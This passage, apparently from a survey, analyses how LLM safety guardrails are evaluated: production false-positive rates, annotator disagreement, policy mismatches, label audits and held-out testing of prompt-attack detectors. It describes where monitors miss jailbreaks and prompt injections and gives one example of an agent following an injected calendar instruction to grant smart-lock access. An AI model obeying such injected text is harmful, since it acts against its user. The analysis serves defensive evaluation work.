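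The match may not last, either. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies guards whose threshold stays fixed while developers update the model underneath. It divides a guard's actual false-positive rate by the rate its developers intended, so a ratio of 1 means the guard is on target. The same ratio is a simple way to check whether a threshold set on a benchmark works in a product.

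### False alarms on live traffic

Developers with a working service can estimate a guard's false-positive rate from live messages. These messages have no labels, so developers see only the share that the guard flags. When harm is very rare, this share is close to the false-positive rate and can't be much lower. If a guard flags 0.05% of messages, its false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. Developers can't measure recall this way, so they still need attacks or labelled examples.

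Anthropic has published several such measurements for its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical and other weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that an early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement, this increase wasn't statistically significant, so even 5,000 real conversations were too few to measure it precisely.

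Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while staying under limits on false positives. For example, the system could raise the false positive rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points on WildChat's longer conversations and five points on OR-Bench. False positives rose more noticeably on chemistry-related questions, so a chemistry teacher could see more of them than the overall rate suggests.

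In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a newer system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure covers every query the system would have refused, including any harmful ones.

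Anthropic also presents the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. This compares an increase in refused conversations with a share of flagged queries, and the systems covered different weapons. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop to 0.05% is about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

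These measurements also show how well a public log can stand in for live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the older design and one of the intermediate ones to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the older design refused 0.073% and the intermediate one 0.038%.

WildChat therefore gave the right order of magnitude, but the intermediate design could have used a noticeably stricter threshold without exceeding 0.1%.

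More recent announcements give only relative changes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported about 85% fewer biology-related "fallbacks", in which the system switches a user to a less capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. An 85% reduction could be a drop from 1% of messages to 0.15%, or from 0.1% to 0.015%, and users would notice the first much more.

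A developer may also accept more false alarms on purpose. Anthropic explains in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks, so its classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses.

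## Disagreement over what counts as harmful

A guard's recall and false-positive rate depend on which texts the annotators labelled harmful, and annotators often disagree. Suppose a user asks how many painkillers would be dangerous, and the chatbot refuses to answer. Two annotators with the same instructions may read the question differently, one as a sign of suicidal intent and the other as ordinary caution. Two benchmarks may also have different policies, with one banning any question about overdoses and the other banning only encouragement of self-harm. Annotators who agree about the question will still label the exchange differently if one judges the user's request and the other judges the chatbot's refusal.

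Adding annotators and taking a majority vote can help even out differences in how individuals interpret a text, but it can't settle disagreements that arise because annotators apply different policies or judge different things, since both labels may then be correct.

### Agreement between annotators

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts that two annotators label the same way, but it is misleading when harmful texts are rare. Two annotators who each flagged a random 7% of messages would agree on about 87% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, p_e:

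kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Fleiss' kappa, used for WildGuardTest, extends the idea to three or more annotators. On both scales, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Lin and colleagues reported 96.11% agreement on the trial batch for ToxicChat, in which 7.22% of messages were toxic. If each annotator called 7.22% of the messages toxic, chance agreement would be 0.0722² + 0.9278², or 86.6%. Kappa is then (0.961 − 0.866) / (1 − 0.866), which is about 0.71. This assumes that 96.11% is the average agreement between pairs of annotators. If it is instead the share of messages that all four annotators labeled the same way, kappa would be between 0.81 and 0.85.

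*CourtGuard* quotes a much lower agreement for BeaverTails, 81.68%. About 55% of the labels in BeaverTails are "unsafe", so chance agreement is only about 50%, and kappa is 0.63. Correcting for chance therefore removes most of the gap between the two datasets.

Agreement between annotators also suggests roughly what F1 a guard can reasonably reach. If two annotators each label a share p of the texts harmful and disagree on a share d of them, scoring one against the other gives an F1 of 1 − d/(2p). The table applies this formula to three datasets, assuming that the published figures describe pairs of annotators.

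| Dataset | Share harmful | Agreement | Kappa | F1 of one annotator against another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, trial batch | 7.22% | 96.11% | 0.71 (calculated) | 0.73 |
| BeaverTails | about 55% | 81.68% | 0.63 (calculated) | 0.83 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | about 45% | 78% (calculated) | 0.55 | 0.75 |

ToxicChat has the highest agreement but the lowest F1, because it has so few toxic messages that even a few disagreements lower F1 considerably. A guard can still score above 0.73 on the finished dataset. Lin and colleagues discussed their disagreements before choosing the final labels, which should therefore be more consistent than one person's first judgment.

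WildGuardTest also improves its labels by taking majority votes, but many of those votes were close. When three annotators split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so if pairs disagree on 22% of prompts, about a third of the prompts had a split vote. On those prompts, a guard that gives the same answer as the dissenting annotator is marked wrong. Agreement was slightly lower for harmful responses (0.50) and higher for refusals (0.72), probably because annotators judging a refusal need to decide only whether the chatbot declined, not whether its answer could hurt anyone.

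A detailed policy may help annotators agree. For the paper on CourtGuard, a moderation system, three annotators labeled nine sets of responses, most of them produced by jailbreaks. They followed a policy from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, and their average kappa was 0.786. That average is somewhat inflated because the paper counts kappa as 1 for two sets where it is undefined. All the responses in each of those sets appear to have the same correct label, so chance agreement is 100%. The other seven sets average 0.72.

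The same study shows why neither raw agreement nor kappa is enough alone. Annotators agreed unanimously on 92% of responses to one jailbreak, DAN, and on 83% of responses to another, AutoDAN. Yet kappa was lower for DAN (0.527) than for AutoDAN (0.773), probably because nearly all the DAN responses received the same label. Responses to Puzzler, an attack that hints at a harmful request without stating it, were the hardest to judge, and annotators were unanimous on only 64% of them.

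Judging whether an attack succeeded can be difficult too, as the frequent disagreements over Anthropic's red-team conversations showed.

### Differences between groups of annotators

Groups of people can differ in what they consider harmful, and a majority vote can hide this. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built the DICES dataset in 2023 to study such differences. Most safety datasets have a few ratings per text, but one part of DICES has 350 conversations with more than 100 ratings each. Another part has 990 conversations rated by people in the United States and India. The team also recorded raters' characteristics, such as age, gender and ethnicity, and found that ratings of the same conversations differed between groups.

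When a benchmark has three annotators per item, its labels can depend on which group the annotators come from. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would call a certain conversation unsafe. By majority vote, a panel of three people from the first group would label it unsafe 65% of the time, compared with 35% for a panel from the second. Either panel would produce a majority label, and the finished benchmark would not show that the choice of panel had affected it.

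Adding more annotators from the same group wouldn't resolve disagreement between groups over what is harmful. A large enough panel would almost always reach its own group's majority view, which would only make the labels look more reliable. A developer whose users differ from the annotators may therefore need to have people similar to those users relabel a sample of messages.

### Differences between policies

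Most policies ban obvious harms such as instructions for making a bomb, but they differ on less extreme material. CourtGuard gave one rival guard an MLCommons-based policy that prohibits responses offering medical, legal or financial advice without a disclaimer. Qwen3Guard's policy has no such category. A benchmark built on the MLCommons-based policy would therefore count some of Qwen3Guard's "safe" verdicts as misses, even if Qwen3Guard had applied its own rules perfectly.

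Political content produces a much larger gap. Qwen3Guard's policy covers false information about government actions, historical events and public figures. Qwen Team tested this category on 1,412 Chinese prompts, 862 of them harmful. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 88.6 in strict mode, while the other guards scored between 5.7 and 48.3. Flagging every prompt would have given an F1 of 75.8. The other guards mostly followed rules that allow such prompts, so their low scores are weak evidence about their ability to recognise the content.

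An experiment in *CourtGuard* comes closer to isolating the effect of the policy text. The CourtGuard system retrieves relevant passages from its policy documents before reaching a verdict. Its developers ran it with the MLCommons policy alone, then added OpenAI's usage policies, keeping the model and the test items the same. With Llama-3-70B as the model, F1 on a sample of WildGuard's data rose from 0.73 to 0.80. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the JailJudge jailbreak benchmark rose from 84.0% to 88.7%. The developers conclude that the system benefits from a more comprehensive policy. The gains can also be described as the combined policy matching these benchmarks' labels better than the MLCommons policy alone.

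Training on shared labels can also remove much of the difference between guards. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* tests eight guards from the Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma families on GuardZoo, which relabels nine datasets under one policy. Their accuracy in separating safe from unsafe items ranged from 45% to 77% before further training on GuardZoo, and from 87% to 89% afterwards.

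Part of this gain probably comes from learning the style of the source datasets, because the training and test items came from the same seven sources. But the spread shrank from 32 points to about two, so much of the original gap must have come from things that training could teach, including GuardZoo's definitions of harm and its answer format, rather than from fixed differences in ability.

### GuardZoo's relabelling

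GuardZoo puts nine datasets under one policy by merging overlapping categories, such as WildGuardMix's "violence and physical harm" and BeaverTails' category for violence, into 15 kinds of harm. Some of these reflect choices that other developers would not make. For example, the policy counts "controversial topics and politics" as unsafe, as well as an AI agent's breach of its user's instructions, such as deleting emails without permission.

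In work published in May 2026, three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) labeled every item. Each model classified the item as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, identified which of the 15 categories applied. All three agreed on both points for 20,133 of the 32,460 items, and only those labels were accepted. Human annotators settled the other 12,327, or 38%.

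That 38% overstates how often the models disagreed about whether an item was safe, because all three could label it unsafe and still disagree about its categories. In one example, a user asks an AI agent to read a calendar entry. The entry contains an instruction to give another person permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent follows it. GuardZoo labels this as a breach of agent safety, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour. If one model had omitted any of these categories, the item would have gone to a human annotator.

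In GuardZoo, 35.17% of unsafe items belong to several categories, so category mismatches could be common. Suppose each of the three models chose the expected categories for 85% of unsafe items, and their mistakes were independent. All three would then choose the expected categories for only about 61% of those items, even if they always agreed on which items were unsafe.

The three models may all agree on a wrong label, especially if their developers trained them on similar text or with similar ideas of safety. The procedure would then accept that label without human review. The paper calls GuardZoo "human-annotated", but 62% of its labels came from models alone.

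The human annotators handled the harder cases. They trained on the categories, passed a qualifying exam and worked from written definitions with examples. GuardZoo reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations and checked new work every day. These are sensible precautions, but the paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with one another or how many of the original datasets' labels changed. The second figure would have shown how much the shared policy differs from the old ones.

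### CourtGuard's audit of ToxicChat

CourtGuard judges a chatbot's response by having one model argue that it is harmful, another defend it, and a third decide. Many of its apparent errors on public benchmarks looked reasonable to its developers. They reviewed the cases where its verdict differed from the benchmark's label, and changed the label only when three human auditors all accepted CourtGuard's reasoning. In their samples, this changed 14.67% of the labels for BeaverTails and 14.44% (39 of 270) for ToxicChat.

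*CourtGuard* gives three reasons for the changes to ToxicChat:

- Some items had an empty or missing response. An empty response can't help anyone cause harm, so the auditors called these items safe, although the user's message could still be toxic.
- Merging ToxicChat's separate toxicity and jailbreak labels makes a jailbreak attempt harmful even when the chatbot refused it.
- Many sexual or harassing messages were borderline, and the MLCommons and OpenAI policies treat some of them differently.

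The first two reasons stem mostly from a difference in what is being judged, not from careless annotation. ToxicChat's labels describe the user's message, whereas CourtGuard judges the chatbot's reply, and a toxic message can receive a harmless reply. Changing the label to "safe" makes such an item suitable for testing a guard that reads responses, but wrong for testing one that filters prompts. The CourtGuard paper's appendix acknowledges this and describes the changes mainly as a mismatch of objectives, but elsewhere the paper refers to "label noise" and presents the audited labels as corrections.

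With gpt-oss-20b and two rounds of debate, CourtGuard's accuracy on ToxicChat rose from 72% to 86% after the audit, and its F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.78. The 14-point rise in accuracy is almost exactly the share of labels that changed. This is expected, because the auditors reviewed only items where CourtGuard disagreed with the label, so every change turned one of its errors into a correct answer. They did not review items where CourtGuard and the original label were both wrong. The auditors also saw CourtGuard's reasoning before deciding, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

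Other guards also scored higher on the new labels, which suggests that the labels do not just reproduce CourtGuard's own classifications. WildGuard's accuracy on the ToxicChat sample rose from 66% to 77%, and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard rose from 66% to 78%. Both must have already classified most of the relabeled items as the auditors later did. But CourtGuard's F1 lead over WildGuard grew from about five points to 12, and at least some of that increase comes from how the developers chose items for review.

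Some of the label changes on other benchmarks are also debatable. One HarmBench request asks where in Los Angeles to find "chop shops", which take apart stolen cars. The chatbot suggested contacting the police and the vehicle licensing department, and asking at salvage yards. The auditors changed the label from "safe" to "unsafe" because they considered the advice useful for locating criminals' premises, but someone trying to recover a stolen car might ask the same question.

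The changes to BeaverTails labels that the paper shows are easier to defend. For example, BeaverTails had labelled as unsafe a description of the foxglove plant that warns about its toxicity and an explanation of what forensic investigators look for near a dead body. Both labels look like mistakes under most policies. Annotators may have reacted to the subject instead of the answer.

The 14.44% figure shouldn't be applied to ToxicChat as a whole. The developers list 90 jailbreaks among their 270 items, but jailbreaks make up less than 2% of the full dataset. Since refused jailbreaks are one of the main reasons for the changes, a random sample would probably have needed far fewer changes.

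### A check on 150 labels

Hu checked benchmark labels without favouring any of the tested guards. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, labelled 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. They received a written policy but not the existing labels. GPT-5.5's labels agreed with the existing ones at a kappa of 0.89, and Claude's at 0.87. The two models agreed with each other slightly more, at 0.92.

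These figures correspond to eight disagreements with the labels for GPT-5.5 and ten for Claude. Half of them came from Aegis, where GPT-5.5 differed from four of the 25 labels and Claude from five. The models agreed with each other on 24 of the 25 Aegis items, so they probably differed from the labels because the labels don't match the written policy, not because the texts are unusually hard to interpret. This mismatch may be because Aegis gives each conversation a single label, which can be "unsafe" even if the chatbot refused.

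On BeaverTails, one model disagreed with one of the 25 labels (4%) and the other with two (8%). Both rates are lower than the 14.67% of labels that CourtGuard's auditors changed, but 25 items are too few to show a real difference. If 14.67% of labels were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain two or fewer wrong labels about a quarter of the time.

Hu's check didn't include ToxicChat, so it can't settle whether that dataset's labels are correct. The ToxiChat in Hu's study is an older dataset of dialogues. The check also relied on models that may have seen these public benchmarks and their labels during training. Within those limits, it suggests that judges agree with most labels when they have a written policy and look at the same kind of text as the original annotators. CourtGuard's auditors found more labels to change on ToxicChat partly because they judged a different part of the conversation.

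### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

Qwen3Guard handles policy differences through its "controversial" verdict, which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode as safe. Qwen Team mostly found controversial texts by looking for disagreement between models, although the name suggests disagreement between people. In early experiments, the team noticed that changing the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples changed a guard's verdicts on borderline texts. It therefore split the training data in half and trained two models on one half, using a different ratio for each. Both models then labelled the other half, and any text on which they disagreed became "controversial". The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process, and later used a larger model to clean up the labels.

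A "controversial" verdict is a prediction that a text lies near the boundary between safe and unsafe in Qwen Team's data. The boundary may lie elsewhere under other policies. An operator who wants to allow erotic fiction but ban all medical advice couldn't do so by switching modes, because each mode makes the guard stricter or looser on every topic at once.

The F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter version on English prompts show how much the choice of mode matters:

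| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| Average (calculated) | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Strict mode scores higher on five of the seven benchmarks. Two of those, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, contain no harmless prompts, so flagging more texts can never lower the score. Their results therefore can't show which policy suits a real service.

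Both averages are below PolyGuard-Qwen-7B's 87.0. Qwen Team reports 90.0 by using the score from Qwen3Guard's better mode on each benchmark, which gives Qwen3Guard two attempts at every benchmark and PolyGuard-Qwen one.

An experiment with the 4-billion-parameter version supports this reading. Qwen Team trained it with and without the "controversial" label. The model without the label averages 85.8 over the seven benchmarks. The model with it averages 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode, but 89.4 if the better mode is counted for each benchmark. The label helped with particular policies, even though it didn't improve the average in either fixed mode. On ToxicChat, loose mode scored 80.9, almost ten points more than the model without the label. An operator whose rules resemble ToxicChat's would benefit if they knew in advance which mode to use.

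#### Policy or prevalence

Qwen Team attributes the differences between modes to the benchmarks' policies, describing Aegis as strict and ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation as more permissive. But Aegis also has a much larger share of harmful prompts, about 65% compared with 7% for ToxicChat's full test half, which could produce a similar pattern. When harmful prompts are rare, false positives lower F1 more, so loose mode has an advantage even if both benchmarks use the same rules.

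The prevalence of harmful examples in each benchmark could explain the strict scores by itself, without any difference in policy. A guard with a recall of about 0.86 and a false-positive rate of about 0.05 on both benchmarks would score close to 0.69 on ToxicChat and 0.91 on Aegis.

Prevalence alone can't explain the loose scores. If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, F1 can't fall as harmful texts become more common. Yet loose mode scores 82.8 on ToxicChat and only 76.0 on Aegis, where harmful texts are more common, so something else must have lowered the Aegis score by at least 6.8 points. The full effect is probably larger. If loose mode wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages on ToxicChat, it would need a recall of about 0.80 to reach 82.8, and the same rates would give it about 89 on Aegis. Policy is the most likely cause, although Aegis prompts may also be worded in ways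 that loose mode handles badly.

The published F1 scores also limit what share of the "controversial" prompts each benchmark can label harmful. Strict mode flags exactly these prompts in addition to those flagged in loose mode. Let TP be the number of harmful prompts flagged in loose mode, D the total number flagged in loose mode plus the number labelled harmful, and m the number of controversial prompts, of which h are labelled harmful. Moving from loose to strict mode changes F1 from 2TP/D to (2TP + 2h)/(D + m). Since h can't exceed the number of harmful prompts that loose mode missed, the scores imply that at least two-thirds of the controversial prompts in Aegis are labelled harmful, compared with at most a quarter in ToxicChat.

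The difference in how common harmful prompts are in the two benchmarks could produce even this gap on its own. If the "controversial" verdict were twice as common among harmful prompts as among harmless ones on both benchmarks, about 79% of controversial prompts in Aegis would be harmful, compared with 13% in ToxicChat. Qwen Team could separate the two causes by publishing recall and false-positive rates for both modes, or by having the same annotators label a sample from each benchmark under one policy.

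The choice of mode matters much less for responses. Across the seven English response benchmarks, strict mode averages 83.6, and choosing the better mode for each benchmark raises the average only to 83.9. PKU-SafeRLHF is the main exception, with 70.5 in strict mode and 64.2 in loose mode. Qwen Team suggests that benchmark designers disagree more about prompts because some would block a risky request immediately, while others would let it through and rely on the chatbot to answer safely. Once the chatbot has answered, that choice no longer matters, and a guard can judge the answer itself.

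## Guardrails tested on prompts unlike their training data

A guard can score very differently on two benchmarks that follow the same policy, because people can word the same harmful request in many ways that its training examples don't cover. A guard trained mostly on blunt one-line requests may miss the same request inside a story or an email. Researchers call this difference between training and test texts a distribution mismatch. They measure its effect with a held-out-source test, which uses a dataset that contributed nothing to training.

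### An early test on ToxicChat

In 2023, Lin and colleagues trained one version of RoBERTa-base, a small language model often used for classification, on each of six older toxicity datasets and another on ToxicChat's training half. They tested every version on the human-annotated messages in ToxicChat's test half. The table gives averages over five runs, in percent.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreak recall |
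|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieReview | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HSTA | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 7.9 |
| Jigsaw | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| ToxiGen | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| ConvAbuse | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
| All six combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

Flagging every message would give an F1 of about 23, and classifiers trained on two of the six datasets scored lower than that. The best training dataset, ConvAbuse, is also the closest to ToxicChat in origin, because it contains abuse that people directed at conversational agents. The classifier trained on ToxiGen had high jailbreak recall, but its precision implies that it also flagged about a third of the harmless messages.

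Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between social media posts and chatbot prompts, since chatbot users ask questions and give instructions instead of posting opinions. That difference probably explains a large part of the gap. But the classifier trained on ToxicChat also learned what its four annotators considered toxic, while the others learned different definitions, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar wording and how much from a different definition of toxicity.

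### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Developers often test a classifier by pooling several datasets, shuffling them and setting some texts aside. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the pool into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. The test texts are new to the classifier, but they come from the same sources as the training texts.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, instead sets aside a whole dataset at a time. For datasets D_1 to D_K, the result for dataset i is:

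LODO_i = Metric(f_−i, D_i)

Here f_−i is a classifier trained on every dataset except D_i, and the metric can be accuracy or AUC. Researchers in other fields already used leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, but Fomin found that developers of prompt-attack detectors had not adopted it.

The experiment used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The classifiers were linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a language model's internal activations instead of its text output. They detect attacks on AI systems but are not full moderation guards.

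Probes on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. They therefore scored a random benign prompt above a random malicious one 0.4% of the time on familiar sources and 8.8% of the time on unfamiliar ones.

Some of this drop may come from the way Fomin pools the scores. Each held-out dataset gets its scores from a different probe, and if one probe gives higher scores than another across the board, the pooled AUC falls even when both rank their own prompts well. Accuracy on single datasets avoids the problem. Six datasets have official test splits, which allow a direct comparison:

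| Dataset | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples, and the deepset test has only 116 prompts, so the small gaps are imprecise. The large gaps would matter in practice. On Enron, which consists entirely of ordinary business emails, the probe's false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

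The size of the gap also depends on the underlying language model. Fomin found AUC gaps of 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B and 16.5 points for Qwen-3.5-2B, although both models had AUCs above 0.99 in cross-validation. The held-out probe caught 98.9% of the injections in the InjecAgent set with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

A test on a held-out dataset can still be too easy if the training data includes a similar dataset. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench separately, the probes caught 71.1% of their requests, compared with 44.6% when both were held out together. Likewise, a moderation benchmark such as BeaverTails isn't truly unfamiliar to a guard trained on Aegis, because both datasets draw on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data.

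#### Learning the source instead of the harm

If every email in the training data is harmless and every request for a password is malicious, a classifier can get a perfect score by checking for an email subject line, without learning anything about attacks. It will also score perfectly in cross-validation, because the held-out examples follow the same pattern. But it will misclassify malicious emails and harmless questions about passwords.

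Fomin's collection makes such shortcuts easy, because six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely benign. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, whereas always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time. A probe could therefore use a prompt's source as a cue, but this result doesn't show that it does. Single-class datasets also don't fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts.

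To look for shortcuts directly, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, each of which ideally represents one concept. A probe gives each feature j a weight w_j. Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset in turn and calculated the feature's coefficient retention:

r_j = the minimum over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

The term w_j^(−i) is the feature's weight when dataset i is absent. If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe but only 0.1 without the Enron emails, its retention is at most 0.05, and most of its weight came from that dataset. A retention near 1 means no single dataset matters much to the feature's weight.

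Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts with Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 with Gemma-3-27B. Moving the cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7 changed the share of shortcuts from 14% to 56%. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were much more common in malicious prompts than in benign ones, so they would have looked like good evidence of an attack to anyone who checked only those frequencies.

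When Fomin removed all 14 features, however, the AUC changed by just 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Overlap between features also makes the retention measure less reliable, because retraining can move weight from one feature to a similar one, leaving a useful feature with low retention.

#### Seven fixes that failed

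Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to removing the gap. Training the classifier so that its internal representation no longer revealed the source raised held-out accuracy by 0.4 points. Giving less weight to large datasets or balancing the attack categories lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0 points, and balancing malicious and benign examples barely changed it. The largest gain, 0.7 points, came from zeroing the 22 shortcut features with Gemma.

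Fomin tried to delete the source information by removing the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. Average accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had no measurable effect. Accuracy on some datasets changed much more, rising 21.4 points on a set of email injections and falling 34.4 on InjecAgent. These results suggest that some features that identify a source also help to identify an attack. For example, an instruction in the middle of a tool's output is both a mark of InjecAgent and a good reason for suspicion.

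These gaps may not hold for moderation guards, which have different strengths. At similar false-positive rates, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the plain harmful requests in Fomin's collection, while the held-out probe caught 64.7%. The probe did better on jailbreaks, catching 59.5% compared with Llama Guard's 28.9%.

### Unfamiliar prompts or harder ones

A guard may do badly on a new dataset because the dataset is unfamiliar or because it is harder. One way to distinguish these causes is to run the same tests on guards that were not trained in the experiment. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) provide figures for this comparison in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*. They trained several small classifiers on 18 datasets, then tested both these classifiers and existing guards on new samples from those sources and on nine other datasets. The false-positive rates below are calculated from their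 results.

| Guard | Trained on the 18 sources by the researchers | F1, 18 sources → 9 others | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Yes | 0.943 → 0.578 | 0.917 → 0.747 | 0.5% → 3.1% |
| DeBERTa | Yes | 0.970 → 0.672 | 0.963 → 0.910 | 0.4% → 2.9% |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 0.916 → 0.720 | 0.859 → 0.755 | 0.3% → 1.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | No | 0.911 → 0.560 | 0.916 → 0.944 | 1.9% → 5.2% |
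| Llama Guard 2 | No | 0.826 → 0.474 | 0.733 → 0.497 | 0.8% → 2.2% |

The share of harmful prompts also fell, from 16% to 3.5%, but this accounts for little of the change. If BERT had kept its original recall and false-positive rate, its F1 would still have been about 0.89.

BERT's drop in F1 alone greatly exaggerates the effect of unfamiliar prompts, because Granite Guardian's F1 fell almost as much and its false-positive rate also rose sharply. The harmless prompts in the second set, which include many borderline messages from ToxicChat, are probably harder to classify, or their labels fit the guards' policies less well. Recall rose for Granite Guardian but fell more for Llama Guard 2 than for any of the trained classifiers. Unfamiliar prompts may still explain some of BERT's decline. Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 2 may also have been trained on some of BERT's 18 sources, which would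 make them imperfect controls.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests guards on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 written for the study. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. The margin of error on the new prompts is about eight points, too small to explain the drop. However, the new prompts are also harder, because they hide the harm in context, while the public ones are explicitly harmful. Granite Guardian 3.2 lost only 6.5 points, so the new prompts weren't much harder for every guard. Qwen3Guard may have relied more on explicit wording, or its training data may have included some of the public prompts.

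### GuardZoo's held-out sources

GuardZoo labels all nine of its source datasets under one policy, so testing a guard on an unfamiliar source does not also change the definition of harm. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* fine-tunes existing guards on seven of the sources and holds out the 6,663 items from ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation.

| Fine-tuned guard | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, held-out sources | F1, familiar sources | F1, held-out sources |
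|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.2 | 83.1 | 91.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.0 | 81.5 | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 88.6 | 83.9 | 90.9 | 65.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.2 | 84.8 | 90.5 | 66.1 |

The four guards score within one F1 point of each other on familiar sources, but their scores span 29 points on held-out sources, where the guard that had come last ranks first. The familiar test would therefore have given a developer little basis for choosing between them.

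Accuracy fell by only three to eight points. F1 fell much more, partly because harmful items make up a smaller share of the held-out sources. The paper doesn't give this share, but its accuracy and F1 scores, together with GuardZoo's total of 16,423 unsafe items, imply that it is between about 15% and 24%, compared with 57% to 60% for the familiar sources. This difference alone would have lowered each guard's F1 to between 60 and 71, even if its recall and false-positive rate had stayed the same.

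Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma both scored in that range, so their results are no evidence that they had difficulty with unfamiliar prompts. The two Qwen3Guard models scored far below it. They caught well over 90% of harmful items on the familiar sources, but on the held-out ones the 4-billion-parameter version caught only somewhere between 30% and 49%, and the 8-billion-parameter version between 23% and 37%. These low catch rates are hard to see in the accuracy scores because a filter that never flagged anything would score between 76% and 85% on the held-out sources.

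It isn't clear why Qwen3Guard did so much worse after the same training. Fine-tuning may have fitted the model to the seven sources and weakened its earlier ability to classify chatbot prompts. Running the original Qwen3Guard on the held-out items could check this, but the paper's held-out comparison includes only fine-tuned systems.

The weakness doesn't seem inherent in the Qwen3Guard family. The paper's own system, RouteGuard, also consists of fine-tuned Qwen3Guard models. One predicts which kinds of harm a text might contain and passes the text to small models that specialize in those kinds. The larger version of RouteGuard reached an F1 of 66.3 and an accuracy of 87.1% on the held-out sources. That is a large improvement on a single Qwen3Guard model, though its F1 is practically the same as Llama Guard 3's.

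### Jailbreak patterns and plain questions

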